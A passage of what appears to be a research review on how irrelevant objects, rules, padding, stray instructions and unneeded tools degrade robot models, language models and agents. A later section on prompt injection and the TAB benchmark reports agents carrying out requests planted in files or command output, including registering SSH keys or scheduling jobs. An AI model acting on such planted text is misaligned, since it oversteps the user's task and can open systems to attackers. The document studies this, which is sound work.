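| π0, single dataset | 100 / 68.1 | 84.7 / 25.2 | 93.7 / 41.3 | 55.0 / 14.7 |
| Magma | 96.5 / 29.2 | 83.6 / 18.3 | 87.1 / 17.5 | 55.6 / 13.1 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 / 39.6 | 61.8 / 18.7 | 90.5 / 23.2 | 50.8 / 7.5 |

With extra objects present, every model grasped the right object less often and completed fewer tasks, but choosing the wrong object explains only part of the drop in success. In the original tasks, the single-dataset version of π0 grasped the right object 87.2% of the time and succeeded 68.1% of the time, so about 78% of its correct grasps led to success. With extra objects, it grasped the right object 61.8% of the time and succeeded 25.2% of the time, so about 41% of its correct grasps led to success. The extra objects may have got in the way, or the model may have mistaken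 where the object should go.

The columns also cover different tasks, so the difference between two columns only roughly measures the effect of distraction. Fang and colleagues report a matched baseline for another set of tasks, and the same model scored 79.9% on that baseline instead of 68.1%.

Two case studies help show when models reach for the wrong object. The researchers counted a wrong-object attempt whenever anything other than the object to be moved changed position, which would include accidental bumps. When they added other objects to the carrot task, success fell but wrong-object attempts stayed near zero. The same happened when they called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable. With that wording and a toy bunny on the table, wrong-object attempts rose sharply, especially for the developers' version of π0. In the other case, the target was a carton of orange juice, and putting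 an orange nearby was enough to cause many wrong-object attempts in all the models.

The bunny and the orange each match a word in the instruction. PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 builds on, could answer simple questions about these instructions and objects before its training on robot movements. The robot training may therefore have weakened this ability.

### When clutter does not lower success

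In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) tested two models, π0 and GR00T, with 0 to 18 irrelevant objects present. They ran 200 trials in each condition and used the same random seeds before and after their changes. One task was to put a spoon on a towel, with forks, spatulas and other similar objects around it. With 18 of these objects, π0 succeeded 43% of the time.

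When the researchers painted the distractors out of the camera image, π0's success rate rose by 34.5 points to 77.5%. The objects were still on the table and could still block the arm, so this is good evidence that most of those points had been lost because the distractors were visible to π0. Editing the image might have helped for some other reason, but it added only four points, from 86% to 90%, in a version of the task without distractors.

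In the other task, putting a carrot on a plate, moderate clutter slightly improved success, but heavier clutter reduced it. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had mostly trained on scenes with many objects, which would make a bare table unfamiliar and therefore harder. Painting out the clutter made the models do worse than leaving it in. An experiment that compared only an empty table with a moderately cluttered one would have missed any distraction that was outweighed by the benefit of clutter.

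The wording of the instruction also affected how much distractors reduced success. The researchers added up to four objects of the same kind as the target that differed in features such as colour. With no such distractors, π0 succeeded 86% of the time when asked for the "green spoon" and 85% when asked for the "spoon with green handle". With four, the rates fell to 75% and 57% respectively. The model needs the rest of the description only when there are other spoons on the table. The extra spoons pass the removal test because the correct movements are the same without them, but they make the instruction harder to interpret.

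Some benchmarks rate a task as harder when irrelevant objects are present. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which uses a real robot, folding a pink towel is an easy task with nothing else present, a medium one with one distractor and a hard one with two. Because the towel and the fold stay the same, comparing these scores would give a useful estimate of the distractors' effect. Averaging scores across the hard tasks would mix that effect with the difficulty of folding towels, pressing buttons and pouring pepper.

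### A boat among other boats

Lin and Kim (2026), in *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, varied how the distractors differ from the target. In a simulated port, a small unmanned boat has to approach an object that an operator has described. An object detector proposes candidates, an image-text model compares them with the description, and a trained controller steers. No language model plans the route. Each scene has distractors that differ from the target mainly in colour, shape or meaning, and the percentages show how often the system rejected each one:

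| Target | Different colour | Different shape | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta floating marker | Red marker, 99.0% | Magenta cylinder, 96.3% | Magenta buoy, 91.7% |
| Large green buoy | Large yellow buoy, 96.7% | Large green marker, 98.7% | Small green buoy, 95.3% |
| Yellow patrol boat | Red patrol boat, 99.3% | Yellow tugboat, 98.0% | Yellow container ship, 97.3% |

The system had the most trouble with the distractors in the last column for all three targets, but only the magenta buoy stands out by much. The categories are also loose. A small green buoy differs from a large one in size, while a tugboat differs from a patrol boat in both purpose and shape. The marker's figures are also not quite consistent. The system failed to reject the magenta buoy 8.3% of the time, yet it chose or reached a wrong target in only 2.3% of episodes. Even if the buoy appeared in just a third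 of the episodes, these failures alone would amount to 2.8% of episodes.

The experiment had no version without distractors, but removing the step that checks whether a candidate fits the description gives some indication of how much selection matters. In the patrol boat task, where the target was among similar vessels, removing the check raised the rate of wrong targets from 2.4% to 47.6% and lowered success from 90.0% to 50.4%. In the marker task, where the target was a bright magenta object, success hardly changed.

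### Looking up the target by its label

The clearest case of harmless distractors is a navigation task in which the robot hardly has to select anything. *MOPA* (Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues, 2023) introduced *MultiON 2.0*, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot searches a house for several objects in a fixed order. When there are three targets, there are also five distractors from the same set of objects. The episode ends if the robot declares that it has found the wrong object.

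One version of the navigator receives the correct label for every object it sees and marks it on a map. If the next target is a backpack, the navigator looks for "backpack" on the map and goes to that location, or keeps exploring if the map doesn't show one yet. It succeeded in 86% of episodes without distractors and 85% with them. In a second set of houses, it succeeded in 81% of episodes in both conditions.

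There is only one object of each kind, so the label is always enough to identify the target, and none of the five distractors shares that label. Distractors made little difference even when a version of the navigator used a learned object detector that made mistakes. It scored 39% without distractors and 38% with them. Three older agents, each trained as a single network, did much worse, finding 13% to 19% of their targets without distractors and 6% to 10% with them. However, these agents had trained on an earlier dataset with no distractors, so unfamiliar scenes may account for some of the drop.

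Extra objects therefore need not make a search much harder. They cause problems when choosing the right object takes more than matching a name, as with the backpack that the user never mentioned or the juice beside an orange. Selection looks like the main weakness in those cases, but it can't be the only one, because π0 often failed after picking up the right object.

### Finding the step that failed

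When a robot fails in a cluttered room, it may have mislabelled an object (a perception error), linked the instruction to the wrong object (a grounding error), chosen the wrong sequence of actions (a planning error) or dropped the object despite a correct plan (an execution error).

One way to separate the causes of failure is to give the system perfect information for a single step. When Raychaudhuri and colleagues replaced their object detector with correct labels, success rose from 52% to 81% for coloured cylinders and from 29% to 81% for household objects. Perception errors had therefore lowered success by 29 and 52 points, far more than the distractors did. Lin and Kim similarly gave their controller the true target instead of making the system find it. In the main test, it succeeded as often as the full system, at 97%, 92% and 90% on the three tasks. The remaining failures were mostly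 steering problems, such as leaving the permitted area or running out of time.

Scoring the plan separately from its execution is another way to avoid mistaking other failures for planning failures. In one experiment in *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), every plan was feasible, but the robot completed only 20% of the tasks because the language model had not given the vision model enough context to determine where objects should go.

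The kind of error can also change as a scene grows. Booker and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on a four-legged robot, first with a few visible objects and then with a map of a large lab and office. In the larger space, the agent that saw the whole scene graph hallucinated more than twice as often and failed on its first step instead of after four or five. An agent given a short list instead did not hallucinate in the larger space, but it had more perception errors because the robot had more to map. Each agent had only five trials in each space, which is too few to estimate error rates reliably.

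When a model controls a robot arm directly, the arm's path gives some clues about why a grasp failed. *TAG* (2026) found that many failures in clutter were plausible grasps that landed slightly to one side of the target or on the wrong object. A grasp on the wrong object suggests a grounding error. A near miss is harder to interpret, because the model may have misjudged the target's position or the arm may have moved inaccurately.

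The orange juice task could separate most of these causes. An experimenter could first give the underlying language model a written list containing the carton, the orange and the plate, and ask which one to pick up. If it chose the orange, the problem would be in linking the words to the object, since there was no image to misread. If it chose the carton but the robot still reached for the orange, the experimenter could paint the orange out of the camera image while leaving it on the table. Any improvement would come from the change to the image. If taking the orange off the table then raised the success rate further, the orange had also been in the arm's way.

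## Do irrelevant rules do harm beyond the length they add?

Solid objects are hard to use as irrelevant distractors because even those off the shortest route usually block some longer plans. Written rules take up no space on the grid, and in a logic puzzle an experimenter can add rules, prove that they don't change the answer, and compare their effect on the model with that of placeholder text.

The proof that an added rule is irrelevant can be very short. Suppose that a puzzle contains the rule "every hot dish is fresh", and the experimenter adds "every hot dish is blue", where no other sentence mentions colour. Whatever else is true, we can make the new rule hold by supposing that all the hot dishes are blue, so it can't settle any question about heat or freshness. In planning, though, a new rule may forbid a step that every short plan needs, and the experimenter has to run a solver to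 find out.

In *RECKONING*, Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to answer questions from a list of facts and rules. It answered 99.4% of questions correctly when the list held only what the question needed, and 70.9% when they added irrelevant facts. But the added facts also made the text longer, which may explain some or all of the drop.

### The same length, with and without meaning

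In *RULEARENA*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) controlled for length in a test based on US income tax. The prompt contains the tax forms, written out line by line with their instructions, and one taxpayer's figures. The model has to fill in the blank lines and give the tax owed or overpaid, and a program calculates the correct amount.

For the distractor version, they took their easiest tax problems and appended further forms with zero for every value. A self-employment form full of zeros, for example, adds no income, so the rules on it don't change the tax. The placeholder version replaces these forms with an equal amount of meaningless text. Accuracy fell sharply with the zero-filled forms and only slightly with the placeholder. How far a model could fall depended on its accuracy on the standard problems:

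| Model | Standard problems, no worked example | Standard problems, one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% |

Only Claude and GPT-4o had much to lose, so they provide the best evidence of how harmful the extra forms were.

A small drop in accuracy on each line of a tax return can greatly reduce the share of correct totals, because one wrong line can make the total wrong. Without a worked example, GPT-4o applied 96.5% of the rules correctly but got only 42% of the totals right. If errors were independent, this would correspond to a return with about 24 lines (0.965²⁴ ≈ 0.43). Lowering the accuracy on each line to 94% would then cut the share of correct totals to about 23%. Similarly, one wrong action in a plan can make all the later actions fail.

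The placeholder is as long as the extra forms but may require less work. The prompt includes an instruction to calculate every blank field. If the zero-filled forms had blank fields, the model had to add up zeros as well as recognise that they didn't matter, and it could make a mistake in each sum.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *QMFOL*, using logic problems that have no fields to fill in. The model being tested reads a set of statements, such as "every student who has passed the exam and taken the final course can graduate", and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. A program builds the logic of each problem. A language model puts it into English and then translates the English back into logic, so that a theorem prover can check that the answer is still correct.

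Irrelevant rules lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by about 26 percentage points, the largest drop of any model tested, and about one point of that came from the added length. The model solved 76.7% of the problems without irrelevant rules, 75.7% with 600 tokens of filler and 50.3% with 20 irrelevant rules, which add about 603 tokens. The program makes each irrelevant rule either by copying a real rule and replacing one of its terms with a new one, or by linking an existing term to some new ones.

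The measured effect of length was one point, but with 576 problems in each condition, the true effect could easily be zero or a few points. The 25-point effect of the rules is far too large to be due to chance.

One weakness of this control is that the researchers appended the filler to the problem but shuffled the irrelevant rules among the relevant ones. Gupta and colleagues found that scattering a problem's sentences can greatly harm performance even when no text is added, so some of the 25 points may come from separating rules that belong together. Researchers could measure this effect by putting the filler between the rules.

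### When blank text does harm

Length alone can also seriously harm performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of blank space between a problem and its question. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank tokens added, the model calculated that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

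In another version, they stopped two small open models from attending to the padding at all. The models could draw only on the problem and the question, which were now further apart. They still lost accuracy:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, 3,750 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 3,750 tokens | Mistral 7B, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | −11.0 | −50.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
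| School arithmetic | −1.7 | −19.6 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −11.3 | −21.1 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Writing code | −5.5 | −50.0 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

Hiding the padding may itself disrupt a model. Llama's accuracy on code fell 50 points when it couldn't attend to the padding, but only 19 points with the same amount of ordinary blank space. Accuracy also fell when the researchers put the blank space before the problem and kept the question right next to the problem, so the distance between the two isn't the whole explanation.

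Performance mostly fell less in larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school arithmetic and about three or fewer on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on arithmetic. Claude lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its results may be unreliable because the paper prints identical figures for it on two tasks.

These results are compatible with the small effects of filler on tax and logic problems. The logic problems had only 600 tokens of filler. If losses grew in proportion to the padding, the losses at 3,750 tokens would imply a loss of 0.3 to 1.8 points at 600, and Qwen3-32B lost about one point. GPT-4o, which was in both the tax and blank-space tests, never lost more than 8.5 points to blank space.

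The content of the padding also mattered in Du and colleagues' own experiments. When they padded the number-adding task to about 7,000 tokens with unrelated essays, Llama lost 59 points and Mistral lost 44. With 7,500 tokens of hidden padding, which the models couldn't read, Llama lost 35 points and Mistral lost 11. A long irrelevant text can therefore harm performance through both its length and its content, and which matters more depends on how much text there is and what it contains.

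### How the harm grows with the number of distractors

Zheng and colleagues ran eight models on problems with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 irrelevant rules:

| Model | No irrelevant rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | Wrong answers out of 576, none → 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 2 → 7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 11 → 21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 16 → 70 |
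| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 44 → 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 71 → 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 81 → 135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.3% | 134 → 286 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 184 → 261 |

Qwen3.5-27B's odds of success fell by a factor of nearly five, compared with just over three for Qwen3-32B. Its success rate fell by only nine percentage points, against 26 for Qwen3-32B, because it started near 100%, where a small drop in points is a large drop in odds. Gemini's odds fell by a factor of about three and a half, but its errors rose only from two to seven, which could be chance.

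DeepSeek-V3.2 was much steadier with reasoning than without it. However, the reasoning version wrote the English text of every problem, and the researchers discarded or regenerated any text that it failed to translate back correctly. The remaining problems therefore all use wording that this model had already translated correctly, which may make it look more robust than it is.

Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right when irrelevant rules were added. GPT-5.4 did improve on one problem about animals, which it solved with five irrelevant rules but not without them. Response times and token use also rose with the number of irrelevant rules, even on problems the models still solved.

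Yang and colleagues measured a similar decline in arithmetic with GSM-DC. Each problem begins as a graph whose nodes are quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. A program picks a path through the graph that leads to the answer. It then attaches distractors using only arrows that point away from the path, so nothing in the solution depends on them.

In one problem, an arts campus has three T&T supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion market than the campus has T&T supermarkets, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has Zion markets. The model has to find the number of meat markets. There would be 16, but the test keeps numbers small by using remainders after division by five, so the answer is 1. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on an engineering campus. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum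 of the three quantities in the solution, which a solver could work out but doesn't need.

On problems with five reasoning steps, raising the number of distractors from one to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. With 100 problems in each condition, chance is very unlikely to explain either drop. Step accuracy requires every calculation to be correct and every quantity in the working to be needed. A model that reaches the right answer but also calculates an unneeded quantity, such as the number of seafood supermarkets, gets no credit. Accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high.

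The experiment had no placeholder control, so length could explain part of the 24-point drop. But fifteen sentences of this kind probably add about 500 tokens, and a similar amount of filler lowered Qwen3-32B's score by one point. Length is therefore unlikely to account for much of the drop.

### A power law that does not match the scores

Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors. For m distractors, they report that

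error ∝ m^δ

where δ measures how fast errors grow. For Grok-3-Beta, they give a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would then multiply the errors by 1.08 on the short problems and by 1.40 on the long ones.

The value of 0.49 can't describe the step accuracies above. Grok's error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15, which gives

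δ = ln(81 / 57) / ln 15 ≈ 0.13

An exponent of 0.49 would multiply Grok's error rate by 3.8, raising it from 57% to 215%, which is impossible. Even if Grok had failed every problem with 15 distractors, the exponent would have been only 0.21. GPT-4.1's scores give an exponent of about 0.10.

The fitted curve may describe a different measure, such as the error in final answers, which starts lower and so can grow by a larger factor. A power law also predicts no errors without distractors, which is unlikely on problems where Grok fails more than half the time with just one distractor. The evidence that distractors lower step accuracy is solid, but an exponent of 0.13 is hardly different from the 0.11 reported for two-step problems, so it gives little support to the claim that errors multiply much faster when the reasoning is longer.

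### Rules that never apply

The irrelevant rules in these tests are connected to the relevant ones, but *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) used rules with no intended connection. The model gets four rules that form a chain, from "if X0 then X1" to "if X3 then X4", and the fact that X0 holds. It has to decide whether X4 is true, false or indeterminate. The added rules have the form "if Y0 then Y1", and they never apply because nothing establishes Y0. The actual puzzles use random strings instead of names like X0 and Y0.

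They tested 16 open models with between 1 and 128 added rules and used 20 puzzles for each number. Nine models stayed at 95% or above throughout: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9b, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral 7B, two versions of Gemma 4 12B and two set-ups of Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The other seven fell below that level:

| Model | Added rules at the first score below 95% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
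| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 64 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 128 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 128 | 80–95% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 128 | 80% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 128 | 80–95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 128 | 80% |

The benchmark also includes long chains in which every rule is relevant, which provide a rough control for length. Phi-4-mini scored 100% with 128 relevant rules but 80% with four relevant rules and 128 irrelevant ones. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored at least 95% with 64 relevant rules but 65% with four relevant and 64 irrelevant ones. The texts are about equally long, so length can't explain the differences. Each score is based on 20 puzzles, so the difference for Phi-4-mini could be due to chance, while the difference for DeepSeek-R1 is barely significant at the 5% level.

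Islam and colleagues say they drew the names for the added rules without checking them against the names in the chain. When they later reconstructed the puzzles, they found two in which an added rule shared a name with the chain. Both were in a separate test on contradictions, so the scores above are probably unaffected. An accidental match also couldn't have made the answer false, because X4 still follows from the original four rules.

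A more serious problem is that the correct answer to every puzzle with irrelevant rules is "true". A model that always answered "true" would get full marks without reading any of the rules. The test on contradictions suggests that some models came close to doing this. It adds a statement that contradicts the chain, such as "X2 is false", and counts only "indeterminate" as correct. The seven models without built-in reasoning almost never gave that answer, and Gemma 3 27B never gave it in 320 puzzles. The prompt doesn't explain what to answer when statements conflict, so these results are weak evidence that the models missed the contradiction. But because Gemma 3 never answered "indeterminate", its perfect score with 128 irrelevant rules doesn't show that it had picked out the four relevant ones. The scores of gpt-oss-20b are more convincing, since it answered "indeterminate" on 72.5% of the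 contradictory puzzles.

Even so, models seem to ignore rules more easily when the rules have no connection to the question. Qwen3.5-9b kept a perfect score with 128 unconnected rules, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B lost nine points with 20 connected ones. The logic problems were also harder, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A model that works forwards from the given fact or backwards from the question never reaches an unconnected rule. If it works forwards, it can apply a connected rule such as "if X1 then D", but the conclusion is useless. If it works backwards, it may try to use "if D then X4" and then have to discover that nothing establishes D.

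Irrelevant rules can also cause errors when they resemble the relevant ones. In the basketball part of their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues gave models 54 rules on player contracts and trades, many of which differ only in when they apply. When a model applied a rule, the problem needed it only about half the time, averaged over the rules. In the airline and tax tasks, where the rules are easier to tell apart, models applied only rules that the problem needed.

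### From conclusions to plans

None of these problems involves planning. Deduction doesn't change the starting facts, so a rule that is irrelevant at the start stays irrelevant. In planning, every action changes the state, so a conditionally irrelevant rule can become relevant partway through, and a careful planner may have to recheck it after each action. Irrelevant rules could therefore do more harm in planning than in deduction.

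Rules can do much more harm than filler of the same length. This is the finding most likely to carry over to planning, because it held for both tax returns and logic problems. The size of the harm will probably depend on how closely the rules relate to the plan. In Malek and colleagues' grid rooms, extra objects that left a simple route open lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by a few points at most. But those objects were all grey and the target was red, so the model could dismiss them about as easily as a rule about unrelated symbols.

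A harder test for the red-ball room would be a rule such as "an agent facing north may pick up only green objects". The rule mentions the agent's direction and an action it could take, but does not affect a plan made up only of turns and moves. Comparing a room with 20 rules like this one to the same room with 20 rules about lifts and car parks would show whether connected rules are also more harmful in planning.

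Length is a bigger concern for agents that act over many steps, because the record of their actions and observations can reach tens of thousands of tokens. Padding of that length lowered small models' scores by up to 50 points, even when the models couldn't read it. Experiments on such agents therefore especially need a placeholder control.

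## When do agents act on instructions and tools that their task does not need?

An extra object or rule can block an agent's route or confuse it, while a stray instruction directs the agent to take an extra action and an unneeded tool makes one possible. In the red-ball room, an agent that finds the note "go to the grey ball" can visit the grey ball before the red one. It still reaches its goal, so its success rate would not show the distraction.

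### Stray instructions and attacks

An agent can come across instructions in a web page, an email or a file. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions there to make the agent act against its user's interests. A stray instruction is there without that intent, for example because a manager wrote it for a colleague or somebody copied it by accident with the surrounding text. An agent that ignores every stray instruction may still fall for an attack, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it works.

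The agent sees only an instruction's text and has to guess why it is there. Researchers who write harmless instructions for a test can accidentally make some look like attacks, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### A useful cue beside a useless request

*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB), which tests whether agents can use helpful text while ignoring a useless request in the same place. The agents are terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. Their 89 tasks, such as repairing a database or setting up a web server, come from an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose instructions contain all the necessary details. For each task, the researchers moved some of these details out of the user's instruction and into a cue, which they put where the agent would probably look, such as in a comment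 in a program. Next to the cue they placed a distractor, which asks for something unrelated to the user's goal.

In one task, the user wants the agent to recover missing records from a database. The cue is that a log file is damaged and there should be 11 records. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the cue. Opus ignored the distractor because it had not come from the user. GPT-5.5 treated it as another requirement, and Gemini as a secondary task to do first.

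The distractors pass the removal test, since the original solution to each task works without them. The researchers also ran each solution together with the action requested in the distractor and confirmed that the solution still worked.

They score the two abilities separately. Cue utilisation, U, is how often an agent solves the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it can solve with the full instruction. Distraction resistance, R, is how often it sees the distractor and does not carry it out. The overall score is

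T = U × R

An agent cannot score well by following everything it reads, which gives it an R of zero, or by ignoring everything, which gives it a U of zero.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
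| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45% | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 64% | 28% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 57% | 34% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 61% | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

The agents acted on the distractor in 59% of the runs in which they saw it, and often they also used the cue and finished the user's task. Each model ran every task three times. Opus resisted the distractor more often than the other models did, by a margin far too large to be due to chance.

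Distraction resistance is a more reliable measure than cue utilisation (U), because a program checks whether the agent has produced the file or other result that the distractor requested. An agent's success varies between runs, so it may solve a task with the full instruction and fail it on another run, which would lower U even if the agent used the cue perfectly. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 may have solved some tasks without needing the cue, since the researchers used only Opus to check that each shortened instruction was insufficient.

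For both models, the overall score is higher than the share of runs in which everything went right. Among runs where the agent saw both texts and could solve the original task, GPT-5.5 used the cue without following the distractor 16% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 3% of the time. Agents may have been more likely to follow the distractor in runs where they used the cue, but these shares and the overall scores also cover somewhat different sets of tasks.

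### What makes a stray request hard to ignore

Mavali and colleagues wrote three versions of each distractor, varying how closely it related to the user's task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the unrelated versions, 68% of those that matched the general setting and 50% of those that matched the task itself. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.

In one task, the agent has to recover lost edits to a personal website. All three versions of the task's distractor ask for a list of installed software packages. The unrelated version says that a policy requires the list, while the closest version says that the list will help recover the missing edits. The second claim is false, but to dismiss it the agent has to work out that a package list can't restore lost edits. The unrelated version is more forceful than the closest one, so a commanding tone probably doesn't explain why agents obey.

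Agents carried out the distractor less often when the cue was removed. With distractors that matched the general setting, MiniMax's resistance rose from 67.8% to 76.6% and Qwen's from 56.5% to 75.7%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that a request seems more credible next to useful information. But removing the cue also left the agents without details they needed, which may have changed how they searched or how much attention they paid to each file. Moving those details back into the user's instruction and leaving only the distractor in the file would avoid this problem.

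Where the text appeared seems to matter less, as long as the agent can read it:

| Location | Runs in which the agent saw the distractor | Distractor carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a command | 1,173 | 66.2% |
| Comment in a program | 848 | 52.5% |
| Data file | 136 | 72.8% |
| Image, video or other binary file | 93 | 10.8% |

The figure for the last group, which comes from only four tasks, is probably low because models have trouble reading text embedded in these files. The other differences are hard to interpret because each task used only one location, so comparing locations also means comparing different tasks and requests.

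Some of the requests look suspicious because they ask the agent to schedule a recurring job or register an SSH key, which can give someone remote access to a computer. They were harmless in the test, but a cautious agent might refuse them on a real machine even if they were relevant. Opus's high score may therefore partly reflect caution about possible attacks rather than an ability to ignore irrelevant requests. Comparing its resistance to these requests and to ordinary ones, such as saving a version number, would help separate the two.

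### Are larger models easier to distract?

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested stray instructions in a simpler setting. Their benchmark, DistractionIF, gives a model one main instruction and a reference text to apply it to. The text contains three instruction-like fragments, drawn from a pool of more than 40. The tasks include translating, summarising key facts and converting text to another format, so they test single steps an agent might perform rather than planning.

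In one example, the user asks the model to extract the names, places, times and events from a report about a server failure. Comments from staff follow the report. One staff member asks for lines of at most 15 characters for a mobile display, another asks for any Python code to follow a style guide, and a manager asks for a numbered list for a presentation. The model should ignore all three requests.

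Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts, the ideal answers and five yes-or-no criteria for each example, and GPT-4o judged the models' answers. A model passes if it completes the main task, ignores all three fragments and keeps the right format. The researchers put the instruction in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in a system prompt, which developers use to set up a model before the user writes anything.

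Averaged over these arrangements and without written reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66.0% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues call this decline an inverse scaling law, meaning that larger models perform worse.

They did not run the tasks without the fragments. If the small models are worse at the basic tasks, this omission works against their conclusion, because it hides how much more the fragments harmed the large models. The bigger problem is that a model can fail a criterion without being distracted. A large model that habitually writes numbered lists would fail the criterion based on the manager's comment, even if the comment had no effect on it. Running the same tasks without the fragments and scoring them by the same criteria would show how often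 this happens.

A small model may also pass because it doesn't recognise a comment as an instruction. That would count as resistance, but it wouldn't show that the model can tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones.

The trend also depends on the kind of model and on whether it writes out its reasoning. The 235-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. Su and colleagues had no ordinary model of the same size to compare it with. Written reasoning made ordinary Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring the fragments, but it helped all three mixture-of-experts models. The leading commercial models generally did better than the Qwen3 family, although none was fully robust.

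Su and colleagues offer an explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under a model. They divided each model's perplexity on distracted answers by its perplexity on good ones. The ratio fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the one with 32 billion parameters, so the two kinds of answer differed less in perplexity for larger models. But all the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the good ones came from Gemini. The ratio may have fallen simply because the distracted answers were closer in style to what the larger Qwen3 models produce.

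The ratio also failed to predict resistance in one case. After it was trained to ignore such fragments, the 8-billion-parameter model passed 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smallest model, although its ratio was only 1.51.

The results show that a larger model can do worse on this kind of test, but a trend in one family of models in one mode isn't enough to call a "law". TAB doesn't show a consistent effect of capability either. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted fewer distractors than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, but the three GPT models showed no clear trend with capability, and one of the two most capable models resisted 94% of distractors. A model's training may affect its resistance to distractors more than its size does.

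### Tools that look useful

Unneeded tools can also mislead a planner, even if no text recommends them. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 unneeded tools to each of 300 tasks. The model had to write a whole plan in 150 of the tasks, and choose the next step after seeing the results of earlier steps in the other 150. A language model wrote the unneeded tools to fit each task's setting without helping with its goal. For a flight-booking task, they might include tools for viewing a seat map, checking airport lounge access or downloading an airline's logo.

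The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the extra tools, averaged over the five quantities. The middle column gives the number of the model's whole plans, out of about 750, that used an unneeded tool.

| Model | Whole plan | Change in points | Unneeded tools used | Step by step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3 → 55.4 | −22.0 | 115 | 85.3 → 78.7 | −6.7 |
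| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 → 69.9 | −7.3 | 46 | 80.0 → 82.9 | +2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 → 67.0 | −12.3 | 50 | 86.7 → 85.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 → 54.7 | −6.6 | 60 | 80.0 → 78.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 → 40.2 | −13.1 | 27 | 78.0 → 79.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 → 21.4 | −5.3 | 77 | 73.3 → 69.6 | −3.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 22.3 → 23.4 | +1.1 | 80 | 77.3 → 74.0 | −3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 24.0 → 25.2 | +1.2 | 98 | 67.3 → 65.3 | −2.0 |
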